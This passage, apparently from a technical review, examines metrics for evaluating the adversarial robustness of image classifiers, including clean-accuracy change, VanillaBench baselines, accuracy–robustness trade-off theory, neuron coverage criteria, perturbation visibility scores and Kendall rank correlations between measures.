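| Images | Defence | CAV | CRR | CSR | CCV | COS | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rand | −0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | not listed |
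| CIFAR-10 | NAT | −6.4 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | −12.0 | 1.7 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | −13.6 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 19.9 | 8.2 | 47.7 |
| SVHN | Rand | −3.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | not listed |
| SVHN | NAT | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| SVHN | PGD training | −2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 44.9 |
| SVHN | TRADES | −5.2 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 33.2 | 14.5 | 51.8 |

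On SVHN, NAT changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, so its CAV was near zero, even though 4.3% of the images switched between right and wrong. With Rand, 5.6% of the SVHN images went from right to wrong, but CCV and COS both stayed below 1% because they exclude those images.

The preprint's entry for TRADES on CIFAR-10 is −13.6 points, but its clean accuracies of 93.4% without a defence and 85.8% with TRADES give a change of −7.6 points. The −13.6 matches the accuracies of 89.4% and 75.8% mentioned earlier in connection with corruptions, so the preprint's tables may describe different TRADES networks.

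Carlini objected that DEEPSEC reused attacks made against an undefended network. This objection does not affect these five scores, because they need no attack. But Carlini also found that DEEPSEC had implemented some defences incorrectly, which can affect the scores because a badly trained defence gives different answers on clean images too.

### Does a bigger change mean a more robust network?

In the journal version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that CCV and COS rise as networks become more robust, but offer only a tentative explanation. The preprint's results follow the same pattern, with NAT, PGD training and TRADES ranking in the same order by CCV, COS and accuracy under PGD on both image datasets.

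This is probably because adversarial training makes a network less confident in general, as Grabinski and colleagues found. A network trained to keep the same label under any perturbation within the budget can't rely on details that an attacker could change, so it often has less evidence for the right class even on clean images. Its outputs therefore differ more from those of the undefended network, which raises CCV and COS. Both scores reflect this side effect of training without testing whether the network resists attacks.

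An exact copy of the undefended network scores zero on all five measures and is no more robust. A nonzero score does not show a change in robustness either. Halving the copy's logits does not change which perturbations fool it, but it lowers the confidence for the cat image, whose original logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, from 0.66 to 0.50. This adds 0.16 to the sum for CCV and 0.015 to the sum for COS.

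Even in the preprint, the pattern depends on the attack. On SVHN, TRADES has almost three times the CCV of PGD training, but its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is slightly lower (44.1% against 46.1%).

Ordinary retraining also changes some answers. Two undefended networks with different random starting weights usually disagree on a few images, so an evaluator who wants to know what the defence itself changed needs a second undefended network as a control.

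### VanillaBench and the choice of baseline

CAV requires an undefended version of the same network, which papers on defences often don't report. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, tried to supply the missing comparison for 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. Like CAV, the calculation subtracts a reference accuracy from each network's clean accuracy, but the reference comes from published results for other networks.

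Bunzel used several references. Some came from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results, including the best accuracy on each image collection, the median, and the best as of the year in which the robust network appeared. Another was the accuracy of the same architecture with ordinary training. Bunzel found such a match for 184 networks, but 94 of the matches are substitutes, meaning related architectures with a published accuracy. These are the mean differences in percentage points:

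| Images and budget | Robust networks | Against the best | Against the median | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The amount of clean accuracy a defence appears to lose can vary severalfold with the choice of reference. The MeanSparse network near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.60%, which is 1.2 points below the leaderboard's own undefended network and 5.9 points below the best published result, 99.50%. The best result is a sensible reference for a company deciding what to deploy. It is less informative about the accuracy lost to a defence, because part of the difference comes from a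 better architecture or more training data.

Matching the architecture comes closest to CAV, but contrary to Bunzel's claim, it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ group used additional training data, which can hide part of the drop in clean accuracy. For ImageNet, Bunzel took many reference accuracies from networks trained with an older recipe, although a better one was available, which also makes the drop look smaller.

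The CIFAR-100 figure of −17.5 is probably too large. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its substitute, which implies that the substitute reached 95.34%. That is the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it would have placed an ordinary network from 2016 among the best ever. The difference would be 5.6 points if measured against the 80.75% that Bunzel lists for a similar network. The mean for exact matches, −14.0, is therefore more trustworthy, though it covers only ten networks.

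Bunzel calls the accuracy gap "universally negative", but at least three robust networks are more accurate than their matched references, by 0.17 to 0.40 points. Two of those references are substitutes, and the third is an ImageNet network. These exceptions are too small to change the general result that current robust networks are less accurate on clean inputs. The loss has been shrinking, however. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust networks was 25 points below the best undefended result in 2019 and about 14 points below it in 2024.

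### Must robustness cost accuracy?

VanillaBench measures what existing methods lose, so it doesn't show whether a better method could avoid the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) informally presents the standard argument that some loss is unavoidable, which concerns data with many weak clues to the right class. Suppose each image has 100 features that average +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. One feature identifies the class only 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every feature by the full distance between the classes, which makes these features look exactly like those of the other class. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore them. If the only other clue is right 90% of the time, the classifier's clean accuracy is 90%.

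Real images may contain features that help a classifier on clean images but change under small perturbations. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that attributes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to these features.

Other researchers attribute the trade-off to the classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, point out that some well-known results on the trade-off cover only linear classifiers, and that Nakkiran had proposed that it arises because classifiers are too simple. They study two-class problems in which the classifier can have any decision boundary. Under some conditions on the data, the boundary with the best robust accuracy lies close to the one with the best clean accuracy. The distance between them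 is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the clean boundary is smooth enough.

This theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but a small shift through a region with many inputs can still cause many errors. Its version for finite training data is also impractical, because the number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget of ε = 0.03, that is more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ examples.

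*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) shows that a loss of clean accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the best classifier gives every feature a weight. If the features vary independently, the best weight for clean accuracy is the feature's mean divided by its variance. The best weight for robust accuracy is the mean divided by the variance plus a number τ, which grows with the attacker's ℓ2 budget. Adding τ reduces the weight of features that are reliable only because they vary so little.

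For example, let one feature have a mean of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another a mean of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01:

| Budget the classifier is built for | τ | Weights | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 20 | 98.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 and 10 | 98.3% |
| 0.54 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.20 | 86.0% |

An attack with a budget of 0.54 reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 0.5% and the last one's to 69.2%. No classifier of any kind has higher robust accuracy than the last one at that budget, so a more flexible network would not help. If both features had the same variance, adding τ would leave the ratio of the weights unchanged, and making the classifier robust would not reduce its clean accuracy.

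The results of Kumano and of Morris and colleagues are compatible. Whether a loss is unavoidable, and how large it must be, depends on the data and the budget. In the example, the loss falls from almost 13 points at a budget of 0.54 to 0.4 points at 0.10. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs well enough to calculate the minimum loss at 8/255.

Experiments show that part of the current loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that an attack could fool with less than a tenth of the usual budget. Training with weaker perturbations of these images improved clean accuracy and barely affected robustness, whereas weaker perturbations of the other images greatly reduced robustness. Compared with ordinary PGD training, their full method, which adds a second change to the training, raised a ResNet-18's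 clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Most of the loss remains, since Bunzel lists a clean accuracy of 93.02% for an undefended ResNet-18.

On some images, a defence may have to give up clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model with "hard" examples, whose useful signal is weaker than the attack budget. In this model, training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them, because the attacker can reverse the signal the classifier has learned to use.

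The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also depends on how robustness is defined. Once the perturbation budget is large enough to change an image's true class, the two conflict by construction under the corrupted-instance definition, but not under the error-region definition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that probabilistic robustness, which relaxes the worst-case requirement by tolerating a small share of harmful perturbations, eases the trade-off in both theory and practice.

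## Data-based measures: coverage of the network and visibility of the perturbation

A network may pass a robustness test because the test images are too alike to trigger its failures. It may also fail because the perturbations are so large that they destroy the picture, which doesn't show a weakness in the network. Liu and colleagues' data-based scores check for both problems, using coverage for the first and visibility for the second.

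### Three ways to cover a neuron

The oldest coverage score is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it along with a program that generates test inputs. A year later, Lei Ma and colleagues proposed finer scores in *DeepGauge*, and Liu and colleagues adopted three of them. To compute these three, the evaluator first runs the training images through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output.

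- k-multisection coverage divides the range between those two outputs into k equal sections. The score is the share of sections, over all neurons, that at least one test input reaches.
- Boundary coverage looks outside the range. Each neuron has two corner regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest, and the score is the share of corner regions that the test inputs reach.
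- Strong-activation coverage is the share of upper corner regions that the test inputs reach.

Suppose a neuron's training outputs range from 0 to 10, k is 5, and four test images produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 11. The 1 falls in the first section, the 3 and 3.5 in the second, and the 11 lies above the range.

| Score | Covered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | 2 of 5 sections | 40% |
| Boundary | 1 of 2 corner regions | 50% |
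| Strong activation | the only upper corner | 100% |

A fifth image with an output of 3.7 would not change the scores, while one with an output of 5 would raise k-multisection coverage to 60%. The calculation uses no labels, so the scores would be the same whether the network classified all the images correctly or none of them.

The number of images also limits k-multisection coverage. If a neuron gives one output per image, each image covers at most one of its sections, so 50 images, however varied, can cover at most half of 100 sections. Scores from tests with different numbers of images or sections are therefore not comparable.

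Liu and colleagues treat a high k-multisection score as a sign of a thorough test, but high boundary and strong-activation scores as a sign that the network receives unexpected inputs and handles them badly. However, a neuron's output can exceed its training maximum without the network making an error. For example, unusually bold stripes could have this effect in a photograph that the network correctly labels "zebra".

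Boundary coverage also depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ PGD, it was 27.8% for the undefended network and 7.2% for a network trained on PGD examples. Under ℓ1 PGD, the two networks had nearly the same coverage, at 7.1% and 7.0%.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that ℓ∞ attacks cover much more of a network than ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks do. For k-multisection coverage under PGD, their tables support this only for the undefended networks. On all four defended CIFAR-10 networks, the ℓ∞ attack gave the lowest coverage of the three. For the network trained with AWP, coverage was 83.2% under the ℓ∞ attack and 87.0% under the ℓ1 attack.

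### The analogy with code coverage

Coverage comes from software testing, where statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Tests cannot reveal an error in a line they never run, so low coverage means that the tests have gaps. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a version of statement coverage for networks. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) makes the same comparison and argues that a network test should exercise more neurons, just as running more statements gives a program test a better chance of finding a fault.

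Ordinary code coverage is not very informative for a neural network, because a single image usually runs every line of the code that computes the output, and what the network has learned is in its weights, not in that code. *DeepXplore* compared code coverage with neuron coverage on ten random inputs per network and found neuron coverage far more informative. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

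Unlike a program statement, which either runs or doesn't, a neuron has a continuous output, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as active. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the neuron coverage of the language model LLaMA-2 on one set of texts was 96.6% with a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1% with a threshold of 0.75. Full coverage is easy to reach with a lenient definition. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports that unusual behaviour remained to be found after coverage had reached 100%.

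Measuring coverage one neuron at a time also misses combinations of neurons. If two neurons have five sections each, there are 25 combinations of sections. Five images could put both neurons in their first section, then both in their second, and so on. This would give 100% k-multisection coverage but test only five of the 25 combinations. Each further neuron multiplies the number of combinations by five.

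Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) point out in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that high coverage may also reflect a bias that the test images share with the training images. If almost every training photograph of a ship shows water, the network may have learned to recognise the water. A test set of ships at sea would exercise the same neurons as the training set and get a high coverage score, but would not reveal that the network fails on a ship in dry dock.

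### New inputs raise coverage, whether or not they cause errors

Early support for coverage came from experiments in which adding adversarial examples to a test set raised coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed that these experiments lacked a control. They found that 5,000 CIFAR-10 images covered 58.53% of the sections in a ResNet-20. Adding 5,000 Carlini–Wagner adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%.

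For their main study, Chen and colleagues therefore kept the size of the test sets fixed. They used nine pairs of networks and datasets, covering images, speech and driving. For each pair and each attack, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, with a random share of adversarial inputs in each. They then calculated the rank correlation between coverage and that share, where +1 would mean that a higher adversarial share always went with higher coverage. These are the results for 29 combinations of network, dataset and attack:

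| Coverage score | Positive, at least 0.4 | Weaker positive | Not significant | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | 1 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Strong activation | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Strong-activation coverage did best of the five neuron-based scores in the main study, but its results varied with the attack. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 for FGSM and 0.14 for Carlini–Wagner. The most extreme result came from a driving network tested with partly blocked camera images. Its k-multisection coverage almost always fell as the share of blocked images rose (correlation −0.99).

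Chen and colleagues also tried sign-sign coverage, which measures the share of neuron pairs in neighbouring layers for which the tests show that a sign change in the first neuron independently changes the sign of the second. Across 200 test sets, its correlation with the adversarial share was −0.54. The result is statistically clear but comes from only one attack (Carlini–Wagner) on one network (VGG-16 on CIFAR-10), because the score takes long to compute. For the same network and attack, the other five scores had correlations between −0.18 and 0.12, so −0.54 is not typical of coverage scores.

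Surprise coverage measures how much the network's activations on each test input differ from those on the training data, and how much of the range of differences the test set covers. One version had a correlation of at least 0.4 on five of the nine pairs. But the evaluator has to set an upper limit on how surprising an input may be. When Chen and colleagues lowered that limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation under Carlini–Wagner fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for one network and from 0.68 to −0.86 for another.

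They also built test sets from ordinary images alone to test whether coverage correlated with the share of natural errors. The correlation was not significant in 45 of 61 cases and never reached 0.4. However, random sets of 1,000 ordinary inputs contain similar shares of errors, which leaves little variation for any score to correlate with and weakens this result as evidence against coverage.

Ren and colleagues used a different control in their study of language models. They took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and changed letters or words to make two versions of each, one that the model misclassified and one that it still classified correctly. Adding the texts that LLaMA-2 misclassified raised its boundary coverage from 45.0% to as much as 67.5%. But over the whole study, adding misclassified texts gave only 0.32% more coverage than adding the correctly classified versions,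 so almost all of the rise came from adding altered text rather than from the errors.

### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

These experiments relate coverage to errors in a test set. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether coverage is related to the robustness of the network itself. They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, and attacked each one with FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. They then retrained each network three times, once with the successful examples from each attack, for a total of 100 networks.

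The study compared 25 metrics: eight for coverage, two for robustness and 15 for attacks and defences. The robustness metrics were the CLEVER score and a Lipschitz constant calculated layer by layer from the weights. Dong and colleagues compared pairs of metrics using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the two metrics rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

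| Metrics compared | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage and CLEVER | weak negative | weak negative |
| Strong-activation coverage and CLEVER | not significant | weak positive |
| Change in coverage and change in robustness after retraining | none | none, apart from one negative |
| Defence scores and change in CLEVER | no comparable pattern | positive |

The τ between neuron coverage and CLEVER ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.29, the two metrics rank about 64% of pairs in opposite orders, versus 50% by chance. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant on either dataset. Most of the coverage scores agreed with one another, so the lack of a relationship with robustness is unlikely to come from one badly designed score.

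The retraining result matters most in practice, because developers hope that tests with high coverage will help them build a more robust network. Dong and colleagues point out that fixing a bug in ordinary software improves the program, while retraining may produce a rather different network that isn't guaranteed to be more robust.

The positive results for defence scores call for more caution. On CIFAR-10, the gain in CLEVER correlated moderately with CAV (the change in clean accuracy) and CRR (the share of answers that retraining corrected). Dong and colleagues suggest that these easily computed scores could help estimate whether a defence works. But Liu and colleagues found that all four defended CIFAR-10 networks were much more robust than the undefended one despite losing 9.5 to 14.9 points of clean accuracy, so a loss of clean accuracy does not show that a defence has failed.

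Dong and colleagues would have excluded all four of those networks from their study. They accepted original CIFAR-10 networks with accuracy above 80% but required more than 85% after retraining, which ruled out any defence that gained robustness but lost much accuracy. They also added a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training data, whereas PGD training keeps generating new ones against the current network.

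The study's measures of robustness also have limits. Because CLEVER is slow on GoogLeNet, they reduced the calculation to 50 images and 50 batches of samples, a tenth of the batches in the original method. CLEVER can also overstate the robustness of a network whose gradients are masked, and training on FGSM examples can mask them. The study is therefore good evidence that coverage does not track these two scores, but only indirect evidence about robust accuracy. The correlations also varied with the type of network, and those for the GoogLeNet family often had the opposite sign from the rest.

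### Should coverage track errors at all?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage should not be expected to track the number of errors a test set reveals. A test set of only adversarial examples may reveal many errors and still leave most ordinary inputs untested. In software, too, one test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a full set of tests that all pass. If they are right, coverage can still be useful despite the weak correlations, but it cannot replace counting errors.

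Coverage could still measure how varied a test set is. In 26 of the 33 configurations they tested, Ren and colleagues judged coverage an effective measure of how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 they judged it an effective measure of how evenly the inputs were divided among classes. A low score can thus warn an evaluator that a test set is narrow. But variety is ambiguous. Kim and colleagues give the example of 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs, which look repetitive to a person but may produce very different activations in the network.

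They also list three properties that a coverage score needs. It must not fall when testers add tests, must not depend on the order of the tests, and must have a known maximum so that testers know when to stop. The scores that count sections and corners have all three.

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), a score from 2023, has none of them. It is the average size of the covariances between neurons in a layer, summed over layers. For a single neuron, this is the variance of its outputs, so adding tests can lower it. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a score of 100, and adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The same problem appears in Ren and colleagues' results on real models, where adding adversarial texts lowered NLC in all 13 combinations of model and attack in their tables.

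NLC's inventors suggested updating the score only when a test raises it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the outputs 10 and −10 come first and 62.5 if they come last. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42% in practice.

### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Kim and colleagues accept that coverage may still be useful for generating tests. A coverage-guided tool changes existing inputs, keeps the changed inputs that trigger something new in the network, and then changes those further. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that internal states rarely produced by familiar inputs are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar ones. *DeepXplore* used coverage this way, searching for inputs that activated new neurons and for which several networks gave different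 outputs.

The measured benefit of coverage guidance is small at best. Ren and colleagues report that it produced slightly more adversarial texts, but they give the increase as 4.56% in their abstract and 3.35% in their introduction. Zenan Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that coverage offers no advantage over conventional attacks such as FGSM for finding adversarial examples. They considered coverage scores too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors, which are rare. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that a search produced fewer failing inputs when it took neuron coverage into account.

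Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner summarise both of those studies in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) and report a direct comparison on a more realistic task. They trained a network to find people in photographs of crowds, then altered 5,000 other photographs with natural changes or an attack. In one version of the experiment, an altered photograph counted as a bug if detection became much worse. In the other, it also had to raise coverage. They added the bugs to the training data and retrained the network.

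Retraining improved detection by an average of 26% to 64% relative to the original network, depending on the type of robustness. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried neuron, boundary and strong-activation coverage, but found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped. The benefit came from retraining on failures, regardless of how the researchers had selected them.

A gradient attack is a strong alternative to coverage-guided testing because it searches for errors directly, while a coverage-guided tool searches for new neuron activity that may lead to errors. Someone who can read a network's neurons can usually compute its gradients too. Coverage guidance is therefore most promising when the aim is a varied set of tests rather than the largest number of errors within a budget.

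### Measuring how visible a perturbation is

The other data-based scores in the framework by Liu and colleagues compare each altered image with its original. All three are averages over the m attacks that succeed. The first, average ℓp distortion (ALD), divides the size of the perturbation by the size of the image:

ALD = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ / ‖xᵢ‖ₚ

If every value in an image is 0.5 and the attack changes each by 0.03, the distortion is 6% in any of the three norms.

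Average structural similarity (ASS) uses SSIM, a standard score for comparing images:

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two images, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and s is their covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are small. Identical images score 1, and a lower score means a more visible change.

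Perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) reflects the fact that people notice noise more easily in a clear sky than in grass. It divides the change δⱼ at each pixel by the standard deviation of the pixels around it, and adds up the results:

PSD = (1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ δⱼ / std(region around pixel j)

Suppose an attack adds the same noise, ±0.03 at random, to a smooth region and to a textured one, without changing the mean:

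| Region | Standard deviation | PSD per pixel | SSIM, usual constants | SSIM, constants as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.01 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Grass | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The PSD column ignores the sign of each change. By PSD, the noise is 20 times more visible in the sky, and SSIM with its usual constants also shows a large difference. The last column uses the constants that Liu and colleagues print, 0.01 and 0.03. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual constants are the squares of these numbers. Without the squaring, c₂ is so large that it hides the noise in the sky, where people would notice it most.

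### Why a fixed budget largely sets the scores

FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, whatever network it attacks. PGD has more freedom, but it usually gains by using most of its budget. The average distortion therefore depends mostly on the budget and the images. These are Liu and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Distortion, ℓ1 PGD | Distortion, ℓ2 PGD | Distortion, ℓ∞ PGD | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD |
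|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.7% | 1.9% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| PGD training | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.1% | 52.3% |
| TRADES | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.1% | 50.9% |
| AWP | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 63.5% |

Under the ℓ2 attack, distortion is 1.9% for all five networks, while their accuracy ranges from 0.9% to 63.5%. Because distortion doesn't distinguish the undefended network from the most robust one in the table, it isn't measuring the robustness of the network.

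Distortion would be more informative for minimum-norm attacks, where it reflects the boundary distance and should be higher for a more robust network.

Unlike distortion, PSD varied widely between networks. Under FGSM, it was 70.9 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 201.4 for the one trained with AWP. This is odd because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount on every network. Part of the gap may come from averaging over different images, since each network's average covers only the attacks that fooled it. The signs of the changes may also matter, because the printed formula does not take the absolute value of δⱼ. Increases and decreases can therefore cancel out, and may do so less for some networks than for others.

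Liu and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ attacks are less visible to people than ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Their own results for the undefended CIFAR-10 network show the opposite on all three measures:

| Attack | Distortion | Structural similarity | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 PGD | 0.7% | 99.9% | 2.9 |
| ℓ2 PGD | 1.9% | 99.1% | 22.7 |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 5.4% | 95.2% | 59.1 |

The order is the same for the four defended networks. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ attack had lower distortion and a lower PSD than the ℓ2 attack only on the undefended network. It had the lowest structural similarity of the three attacks on every ImageNet network.

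Even the CIFAR-10 order follows from the budgets, so it doesn't show that ℓ∞ attacks are inherently more visible. With the budgets in the 2021 preprint, a full ℓ∞ perturbation is about 3.3 times as large as the ℓ2 budget allows. In the later tables, FGSM's distortion of 6.5% is about 3.4 times the ℓ2 attack's 1.9%. A smaller ℓ∞ budget or a larger ℓ2 budget could reverse the order.

### Checking the test itself

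These measures reveal little about a network, but they can show whether two attacks had equal budgets. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues report a distortion of about 6.2% for FGSM and about 10% for ℓ∞ PGD on three of the defended networks. With the same ℓ∞ budget, PGD cannot move any pixel value farther than FGSM does. Differences between the images on which each attack succeeded might explain a slightly larger distortion for PGD, but hardly one 60% larger. PGD almost certainly had a larger budget, so comparing accuracy under the two attacks would not isolate the effect of taking more steps.

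Visibility may also matter when engineers choose examples for retraining. On MNIST, Dong and colleagues found that robustness, as measured by CLEVER, improved more when the adversarial examples had lower ℓ2 distortion and higher structural similarity. They found no such relationship on CIFAR-10.

The most important check is whether the true label is still correct after the perturbation. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which DEEPSEC exceeded in some of its tests, any image can be turned solid grey, and a classifier can give the grey image only one label. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, that label is wrong for at least 90% of the originals, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10%.

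Structural similarity (SSIM) would expose such a test. For an image with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the solid grey version has an SSIM of 0.01 with the usual constants. With the constants that Liu and colleagues print, it would still be 0.32.

A highly visible perturbation doesn't necessarily change an image's correct label. A sticker on a stop sign is easy to see, but the sign still means "stop". Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can cause a large ℓ2 distortion that nobody would notice. An evaluator can use the scores to choose which altered images to look at first, but a person still has to decide what those images show.

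## Do the measures rank models the same way?

Comparing the values of empirical boundary distance (EBD), coverage and robust accuracy directly makes little sense, because EBD is a distance, coverage is a share of neuron ranges, and robust accuracy is a share of images. But an evaluator can rank a group of networks by each score and check whether the rankings are the same.

### Kendall's rank correlation

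The usual tool is Kendall's τ, which Dong and colleagues used in their coverage study. If two scores put C pairs of networks in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that agreements and disagreements balance. The journal tables by Liu and colleagues contain enough to calculate it for five CIFAR-10 networks:

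| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | EBD | EBD-2 (steps) | k-multisection coverage, ℓ∞ PGD | k-multisection coverage, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 3.5 | 8.6 | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| PGD training | 34.5% | 9.3 | 46.9 | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| TRADES | 35.5% | 9.0 | 46.4 | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 37.7% | 9.1 | 48.3 | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| AWP | 50.3% | 10.0 | 61.0 | 83.2% | 83.0% |
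| τ with AutoAttack | | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Five networks make ten pairs. EBD, which searches in random directions, orders two of the pairs differently from AutoAttack, ranking PGD training above both TRADES and adversarial logit pairing. Kendall's tau is therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. EBD-2, which counts attack steps, differs from AutoAttack only in the order of PGD training and TRADES.

A coverage ranking depends on the attack that produced the test images. In the table by Liu and colleagues, the four defended networks keep the same coverage order under all six attacks. The fragile undefended network accounts for the whole difference between the PGD and FGSM rankings, with the highest coverage under ℓ∞ PGD and the second lowest under FGSM. The PGD results alone therefore suggest that low coverage is a sign of robustness, but the FGSM results hardly support that.

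A high τ means little with so few networks. Perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD), which measures how visible a perturbation is, has a τ of 0.8 with AutoAttack accuracy under FGSM, as good as EBD-2's, but −0.6 under ℓ2 PGD.

EBD may disagree with AutoAttack partly because the two use different norms. EBD measures a root-mean-square distance, which is a rescaled ℓ2 distance, and it ranks the five networks in the same order as ℓ2 PGD accuracy does. AutoAttack ranks them in the same order as ℓ∞ PGD. But EBD values of 9.0, 9.1 and 9.3 are so close that EBD's match with ℓ2 PGD could be chance.

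This comparison covers only five old networks, so it illustrates the method but doesn't prove anything general. If one score ordered five networks at random, τ would be at least 0.6 about 12% of the time and at least 0.8 about 4% of the time. Four of the ten pairs also include the undefended network, which almost any sensible measure should rank last. Without it, EBD's τ falls from 0.6 to 0.33. The pattern also doesn't carry over to ImageNet, where τ between EBD and EBD-2 is −0.2 on the five networks for which Liu and colleagues list both, compared with 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

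### Newer agreement studies

The Robustness Difference Index, which compares distances within and between classes in a network's features, has a much better record. It matched average attack success perfectly on all six datasets in *RDI*, which can't be due to chance, although the attacks on CIFAR-10 were weak.

*ROBY* (2020), which introduced the measure's predecessor, reported that the ROBY score correlated with attack success on networks with comparable accuracy and the same training settings. When Song and colleagues calculated ROBY for their own networks, the agreement mostly disappeared. Calculated from their published values, τ between ROBY and robustness is 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on CIFAR-100, with the sign set so that 1 is perfect agreement.

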